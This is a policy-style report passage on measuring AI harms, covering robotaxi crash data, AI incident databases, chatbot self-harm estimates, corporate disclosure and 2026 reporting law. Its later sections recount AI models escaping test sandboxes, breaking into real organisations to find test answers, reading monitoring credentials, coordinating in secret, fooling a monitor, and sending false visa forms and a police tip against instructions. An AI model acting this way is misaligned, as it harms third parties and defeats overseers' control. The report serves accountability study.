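The 95% figure depends on only about three crashes, and three more would reduce it to 90%. The result for all injuries is much more stable. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers on this measure only if the company had missed more than four injury crashes for every one it counted. That is hard to believe, because the cars record their surroundings and carry passengers who can claim compensation.

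It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison does not show how Waymo would do against a careful, sober one.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, though it had only recently started driverless trips there and the figure probably rests on few miles. The 68% and 82% figures don't conflict, because they cover different years and types of crash. The independent study supports Waymo's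 claim to be safer, but it doesn't confirm the exact size of the latest figure.

### Crashes the police never hear about

Records of human drivers' crashes are incomplete too. A Waymo car's sensors record a minor collision at a junction, but two human drivers may look at the scratches, swap phone numbers and leave without reporting it. In a 2023 study of what crashes cost the United States, NHTSA economists led by Lawrence Blincoe estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that injure someone are never reported to the police.

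That puts the reporting rate for injury crashes at about 68%. If the 1,026 human crashes in Waymo's comparison came straight from police files, the corrected number would be 1,026 / 0.68 ≈ 1,509, and Waymo's 185 crashes would be 88% fewer, not 82%.

However, Waymo's earlier published studies raised the injury rate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes, so the 82% probably includes this correction. In that case, the police files would contain only about 1,026 × 0.68 ≈ 698 crashes, and an analyst who used them uncorrected would find a smaller but still large reduction of about 73%.

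For minor crashes, correcting for unreported cases can reverse the result. If a driverless fleet has four property-damage crashes per million miles in a city where police record three per million for human drivers, the fleet's rate looks a third higher. But if police record only 40% of such crashes, the human rate is 3 / 0.40 = 7.5, and the fleet's rate is just over half that. The 40% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Injury crashes allow a more reliable comparison because the correction is smaller.

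### What mandatory reporting has added

Before the order, NHTSA had few timely sources of information about these crashes, and what it received varied from company to company. Its AV TEST programme lets companies share information about their tests voluntarily. The order now brings in thousands of reports a year from companies that would otherwise have had little reason to disclose crashes.

Some of the reports have led to action. Walters and Watkins describe voluntary recalls that resulted from the data in the order's first two years. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) names reports under the order as the reason for an investigation that began in October 2024 and covered an estimated 2.4 million Teslas. Without them, the agency might eventually have learned of the problem from complaints or the press, but it would have had to rely on someone else to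 notice that FSD was on.

The order contributes much less when dangerous driving doesn't end in a crash. In a separate investigation of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, NHTSA had 62 complaints, four media reports and only 14 reports under the order. A car that runs a red light and hits nothing produces no report, and neither does a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. The Department of Transportation has told developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency services, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, but the crash reports can't show how often this happens.

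In May 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals to add near misses, total mileage and independent verification. It said near-miss reports would increase the burden on companies and that verification would delay urgent information. It also described the order as an early-warning mechanism that was never designed to compare companies. Regulators defend passive reporting of side effects in the same way, and the argument is a good one when the aim is to find defects.

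The argument is weaker when companies advertise their own crash rates. Senator Markey's office cites a Reuters investigation of Tesla's claims that FSD is much safer than human drivers. Tesla had compared crashes in which its own airbags went off with a broader national category, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. It also counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, rather than the 30 seconds used in the order. Both choices make FSD look safer. An outsider could recount the crashes using the 30-second rule, but would still need to know how many miles Teslas had driven with FSD on. NHTSA can demand that figure during an investigation, but everyone else must rely on what Tesla chooses to publish.

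## Public databases of AI incidents: what news-based counts miss

NHTSA's order covers only vehicles. Most companies that use AI to answer medical questions, screen job applicants or recommend videos have no comparable duty to report harm, so researchers rely on databases that draw mainly on news stories. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which editors compile from articles that contributors send in, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs largely with language models.

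### How the two databases gather entries

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, hoping that AI companies would learn from each other's failures as airlines do. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant found most of the early entries by following a list of links and reading promising results from the first three pages of Google searches. Contributors now submit articles through a web form. Editors decide whether each article describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the definition, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system.

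By spring 2026 the AIID contained 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the submissions. That is an average of 40 each, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of articles each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing, or when they ran out of time.

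With so few people involved, the count depends on how much time they have and what interests them. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, for example. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to a problem with data collection, not a fall in incidents. The database also has seven entries on police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

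AIM needs far less human work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. The models also label each article separately, and AIM gives the event the most common label. Another model then writes a summary and compares the event with the ten most similar entries to check whether it belongs with one of them.

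In spring 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 5 December the total had reached about 19,660, according to the OECD. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had grown to 1,597 incidents by 27 July, the date of the copy used in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026).

Some of this difference in size is real. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIM, the AIID and a third database, AIAAIC. They removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred, combined duplicates and were left with 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together contained 2,872 of them (32%), and the other 6,129 were only in AIM. The two smaller databases therefore miss at least two thirds of the incidents that have appeared in the news, unless many duplicates survived the merging.

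### Which harms get in

Tesla crashes are the kind of harm most likely to reach these databases, because they are sudden, plainly involve AI and get wide coverage in English. Richards and colleagues found 41 in the AIID in March 2025, in a category that covers harm to users of the large technology companies' own systems. The federal crash reports from the previous section include 236 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance in July 2026 alone. The two counts cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, but a news-based database clearly contains only a small part of even this well-covered harm.

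A harm can also become too common to be news. The AIID's roundup for February to April 2026 lists 11 incidents of synthetic sexual abuse and related harassment (AI Incident Database). Mengesha and colleagues cite non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example of a harm so widespread that population surveys would measure it better than incident reports.

Other harms go unrecorded because nobody attributes them to AI at the time. On 5 August 2024, share prices plunged in Japan and the United States. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok note in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that the International Monetary Fund linked the plunge to algorithmic trading, but that the existing incident database did not include it. A middle group of harms enters the record only if someone makes an effort to uncover them. Mengesha and colleagues place algorithmic bias in this group because cases often come to light through a lawsuit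 or an academic study.

Language matters more for the AIID, whose articles come almost entirely from English-language media. AIM has a wider reach, and its entries for the first two days of December 2026 include events in Egypt, South Korea and Greece. But coverage of the same risks varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them a much smaller share than outlets in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

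Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so their percentages may not hold for the press as a whole. Still, a database that drew only on one country's newspapers, or on news outlets on one side of its politics, would probably contain a different mix of harms. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, got little attention in the sample.

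The news media's attention also shifts over time. Chen and colleagues found that robots and self-driving cars dominated the AIID's articles from 2015 to 2018, that biased algorithms became more prominent by 2019, and that generative AI became the main subject after the release of ChatGPT. The systems companies deployed changed over those years, so the harms themselves must have changed, but the articles alone can't show by how much.

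The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it, and attention to the rest fluctuates. A theme can lose share while its harms increase. If privacy entries rise from 200 out of 1,000 to 300 out of 2,000, their share falls from 20% to 15% even though their number grows by 50%.

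AIM's website makes a similar comparison for the whole database, reporting that incidents have attracted more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This falling share is not evidence that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure. For example, more stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without making AI any less harmful.

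### Duplicates, warnings and allegations

News-based databases can also count the same event more than once. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. A fatal crash might therefore produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the company settles. AIM lists Anthropic's 2025 settlement of $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books as an incident of 2 December 2026, with a summary that mentions a Croatian author whose work was among those books.

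The opposite mistake is to merge largely unrelated events. An entry dated 1 December 2026 combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, with a real breach of Canadian government systems (OECD). The Canadian breach also has its own entry.

Hazards inflate the total further because they are a much broader category than near misses, and a warning can qualify even if nothing has happened. Of the 17 entries at the top of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) in early December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings by politicians, regulators or other public figures. One was Elon Musk's view that AI could lead to human extinction, which AIM tags with the harm type "Physical (death)". Because the total of 19,660 includes such opinions, it can't be read as a number of AI failures.

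Both databases also include allegations that may turn out to be false. AIM classed a communications outage as an AI incident even though the company denied that AI had caused it (OECD). One of the AIID's most heavily documented incidents concerns fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school. Students and staff reported seeing the images in private chats, but the police recovered none. The entry therefore rests on what witnesses said, which may still be true, since people can delete such images quickly.

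If someone later disproves an allegation, the correction may not reach the original entry. AIM's software writes each summary when it adds the event, and an article that clears the company six months later would fall outside the four-day window. The AIID's editors can revise entries by hand, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) concludes that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable.

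These errors make a database less reliable as a lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting is likely to fall below the true total. Their argument is reasonable for widespread harms such as deepfake abuse, but weaker for rare events that journalists cover heavily, such as deaths linked to chatbots, because a few cases can generate dozens of entries.

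### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much the databases reveal about one serious harm. They looked at conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The table compares the database entries with their estimates of the true numbers:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
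|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries that match | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| AIM entries that match | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| AIM's individual cases, after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful or inadequate share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Removing duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern rather than a single event, reduced AIM's 85 entries to four cases. Of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025, only six were about individuals. Three others reported safety tests, and three were composites.

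Dividing the entries by the conversations would not give a meaningful reporting rate, because they measure different things. Most of the four million conversations probably led to no physical injury, and journalists rarely hear about a private chat unless someone dies or sues. But a reader who relied on AIM's raw entry count would think the problem had grown almost tenfold in a year.

To estimate the number of conversations, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States, then divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic to include its competitors. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million people, and for December 2025 it gives 243 million. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given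 week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every chatbot and every week to get the totals of 4 million and 12 million.

OpenAI had also tested how its models respond in such conversations. From those results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 60% of responses were harmful or inadequate up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied these shares by the number of conversations in each month. The average share fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, so harm per conversation fell by 44%.

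An error in the number of users or in the 0.15% would change the totals but mostly cancel out of the harmful share. The fall in that share depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8%, and on how fast use grew during 2025. If use had been equal in every month of 2025, the average share would have been 40% and the fall only a third.

The finding is therefore largely one company's assessment of its own product, extended to all the others. It has several weaknesses. OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative changes, and gave no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is a guess. The tests used "challenging" conversations, which probably makes the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million too high. Models also tend to do worse as a conversation gets longer, and some users may have chosen older models after safer ones came out.

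OpenAI's competitors may not have improved as much. If they handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and still gave a harmful or inadequate response 60% of the time, while ChatGPT's average fell to 33%, there would have been about 5.3 million harmful conversations that year, or 44% of the total. Harm per conversation would have fallen by about a quarter instead of 44%. The direction of the result would be the same, though it still relies on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT.

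Things can also get worse for one group without the average showing it. Most of the publicised suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion chatbots designed to agree with them. Character.AI, the largest of these services, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's tests do not measure how Character.AI's characters respond.

Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in exposure. In 59% of the runs, exposure rose and harm per conversation fell. In 10% both rose, and in 32% the trend was too weak to classify. The simulation treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is calculated from the exposure estimate, so it probably exaggerates that part of the uncertainty. It can't resolve the larger uncertainty about whether OpenAI's tests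 resemble real conversations.

The yearly totals also hide a fall after July 2025. On these assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week had a harmful or inadequate response in January 2024. In December 2025 the figure was about 29,000, because the drop to 8% had cancelled out a sevenfold increase in use. The total for 2025 was higher only because the numbers rose steeply until July. A regulator who compared whole years would think the problem was still growing when, if OpenAI's figures are right, it had shrunk sharply.

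### What companies say about incidents

Companies could fill some of these gaps, because they have the logs and complaints that journalists lack. US-listed companies must already tell investors about risks and events that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether incidents in the AIID also appear in these filings. They could link 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies, and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months:

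| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Many of the general warnings were only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases, the filing mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm, such as chatbots and misinformation, while in the other 194 it mentioned only one.

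The low numbers are probably not due to a careless search. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in full and found no disclosures their search had missed. The choice of incidents is a bigger limitation. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307, and the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. It also doesn't cover incidents that never reached the AIID.

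The result also doesn't show that companies broke the law. Securities law protects investors, so a filing can meet its requirements and omit most of the harm to everyone else. The incidents companies did disclose mostly had financial or legal consequences, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise. A chatbot's harmful answer can be very serious for the person who receives it without affecting Alphabet's profits.

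Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same with a larger set of incidents. Companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. The two studies share many incidents, so their results are only partly independent. The researchers also checked whether companies had ever warned of the *type* of risk involved, which is a much easier test to pass. Companies had done so for half of the incidents. The share was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% for harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

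In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk the company had warned of in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet mentioned no such risk in its filings before or afterwards. News-based databases already tend to miss diffuse harms such as this loss of traffic, so adding company filings would do little to correct the imbalance.

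Disclosure of risk types has improved, however. In 2022, 68% of incidents were of a type the company had never mentioned, and by the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 26%. Most of the improvement came from companies warning more broadly that AI *might* cause harm, without disclosing that it already had.

Companies seldom explain incidents elsewhere either. In 2023 the AIID's editors began tagging articles that contained an official response from a system's developer or operator. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 articles about 48 of the database's 962 incidents. Richards and colleagues read the articles and found that 97% did not fit the AIID's own definition. Many recorded victims', parents' or legislators' reactions, and others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered.

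One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was a report by the maker of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues note that the companies could hardly deny any of the five incidents, yet did not say what they had learned or would change. The count could be too low, because it includes only statements that someone sent to the AIID and an editor tagged. But unless it missed a great many, official responses are still rare.

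McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes companies' silence about harm largely to the risk of lawsuits. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to the victim's lawyers. McGregor says many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". These records could reveal incidents that no journalist has heard of, but outsiders can't search them.

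## Incidents at AI developers in 2026: what the law required and what companies disclosed

In the summer of 2026, some AI companies searched their internal records, which outsiders can't search, for break-ins by their models. Before releasing a model, a developer often measures how well it can hack by telling it to attack a made-up company inside a closed test environment. The developer may switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out the most the model can do. In several of these tests, models reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. The first case became public in July, and most of the others became known because of it.

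### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 11 July an intruder was inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to the newsletter attacksurfaceai. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intruder. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had escaped from the test environment during a test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

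OpenAI says its security team had also noticed unusual activity. But Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the first signs much earlier. The public learned of the attack within five days and of OpenAI's role within ten. Disclosure was faster than in the later cases, probably because Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the attack before OpenAI had explained anything.

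More details emerged over the following weeks. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. In early August its researchers said the models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge (Fortune, 2026). According to a technical report later that month, the models had also run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool.

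### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and found three cases the next day. They told, or tried to tell, the affected organisations on 27 July and published the cases on 30 July.

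The review covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude broke into a real organisation in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. In four, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model took data from the real one. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. In the last, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one of them. It stopped when it identified the system as real.

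The earliest of these runs dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. Claude had been told in each test that it had no internet access, but the tests were connected by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built them, knew. The victims seem not to have known either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected anything, so they could hardly have complained to a regulator or a journalist, and a passive reporting system would have missed both cases.

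In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a set that the first search had missed. It included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this fourth case on 9 September, seven or eight months after it happened.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others "of similar or worse severity".

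That makes it less likely that many more break-ins are sitting in the same files. But Anthropic chose which files to search and how severe a case had to be, and it used its own model as the reader. It has found that such readers can be fooled. When it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they would have missed the malicious software package, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated. (The wider search did catch that case.)

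### Meta and Google

Irregular also ran tests for other developers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "relevant labs were notified in late July". Irregular had learned of the fault from Anthropic's review, so that review probably also led to the discoveries at other companies.

Meta's case became public on 5 August, when Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited a source who said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the break-in and blamed a configuration error. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) more about what the model had done.

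Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found publicly accessible login details. Google says that the model stopped each time once it identified the company as real, and that Google's security team contacted the affected companies.

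Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google did not tell the public about the episode because it did not consider it an example of "misalignment", which usually means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Google called it a case of mistaken identity in which the model had "acted appropriately", but that label did not change the fact that the model had intruded into three companies' systems.

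### Visa forms and a false police tip

In late September, Anthropic found another group of incidents, involving government services. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. A model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

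Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) also describes attempted break-ins.

At least some of these events happened before the September announcement that a search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious. The announcement could still be true, since filling in a public form is not a break-in and the transcripts of these events may not have been among those searched. But a reader of the announcement could easily have taken the four break-ins for a complete list of the harm Anthropic's tests had done.

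The recipients were unlikely to recognise these incidents, because a false visa application or police tip from an AI model looks much like one from a person. In the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, these cases would drop out at the attribution stage, since only the company's own records could show that a model had sent the application or tip.

### How long the cases stayed hidden

| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Who made it public, and when |
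|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Meta's case | Unclear | Unclear; Irregular told developers in late July | The press, then Meta, 5 August |
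| Google's three cases | May | Irregular told developers in late July | The press, then Google, 18 September |
| Anthropic's visa forms | May and August | Anthropic, late September | Anthropic and US officials, 9 October |

The first five rows contain nine break-ins. The public learned of all nine between 16 July and 18 September, but at least five had happened by the end of May. A chart by date of publication would show a sudden rise in break-ins in late summer, although the main change was that companies had started looking for them.

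The earlier silence had more than one cause. Anthropic apparently did not know about its cases until late July. It had the transcripts, but nobody had read them with this question in mind, much as Becton Dickinson had not reviewed service records that contained reportable injuries. Google's silence after late July was different, because it had been told by then and waited about seven weeks to disclose.

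In September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious claims, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In another case, OpenAI knew that an agent had breached a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month to tell the government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

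In the one case from government testers, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

None of these cases reached the public through a mandatory reporting system, although several reporting laws were already in force. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, people learned of them only from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers.

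### What California and New York require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury
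- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm, which refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

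The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and no published account suggests damage close to the scale of a catastrophe. Deception is the only reporting category that might fit. The models got past OpenAI's controls and read credentials from its monitoring tool. But getting past controls is not necessarily deception, and the incident would also have to be shown to have raised the risk of a catastrophe. According to GovAI, California officials said that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

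If the Hugging Face break-in doesn't qualify, the smaller ones at Anthropic, Meta and Google probably don't either. Fischer and Presta write that no such incident has clearly met California's definition. A count of mandatory reports to the state could therefore leave out all nine break-ins even if every company obeyed the law. The Pentagon's report on 2025 similarly left out the people killed on boats because of how officials defined a civilian casualty.

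New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California, according to Fischer and Presta. The shorter deadline would make no difference in a case like Hugging Face, because neither law would require a report.

Deadlines that run from discovery also do not apply to incidents that a company has not yet discovered. Even if Anthropic's January break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, the 15 days would have started in August, so a report seven months after the event would have been on time.

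### What the EU requires

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the European Union and China had adopted rules requiring incident reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models. These companies must document serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The duty already applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the AI Office could not enforce it until three weeks later, on 2 August 2026.

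Article 73 sets stricter deadlines, which range from 2 to 15 days according to the compliance firm Standard Intelligence. It requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to notify national authorities of serious incidents arising from the systems' use (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025)). A model taking a hacking test inside OpenAI is not obviously a high-risk system in use, so this article probably did not apply.

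That leaves the question of whether the Hugging Face break-in was a "serious incident" under Article 55. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
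- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably caused none of these. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the law required a report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The European Commission's guidelines support their view because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

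The definition also refers to AI *systems*, while Article 55 regulates *models*. A company could plausibly argue that it did not have to report.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but filed no report about the RubyGems incident or about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. The Hugging Face incident was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. If other companies do the same, the AI Office will receive reports mainly of cases that are already well known.

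In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

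Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If so, OpenAI might be fined over an incident it may have had no duty to report.

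### The White House's demand

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report break-ins by their models. The main federal law against hacking also fits these cases poorly, because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and no person had chosen the target. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's case that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

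The government had relied on voluntary commitments until then. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that committed them to four layers of controls and audits.

The administration's tone changed ten days later, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The task force's full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, describes a process in which a company reports an incident at once, tells the affected organisations and the public, repairs the damage, cooperates with law enforcement and adds safeguards against a repeat.

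The demand is much broader than the state laws because it applies even without a death, injury or catastrophe. It would therefore cover the Hugging Face case, Google's three cases and the visa forms. However, the statement did not define an incident or set a deadline in hours or days. "Incidents involving their models" could mean anything from a break-in to a wrong answer about train times, so each company has to decide what counts.

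The statement also named no penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies and called disclosure a "critical national security obligation", but Curi and colleagues point out that it did not explain how the government would enforce that obligation. A company that wants government contracts and goodwill may comply anyway. Compliance is less certain when only the company knows about an incident, because the task force can't punish a failure to disclose unless someone else finds out.

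### Does voluntary disclosure work?

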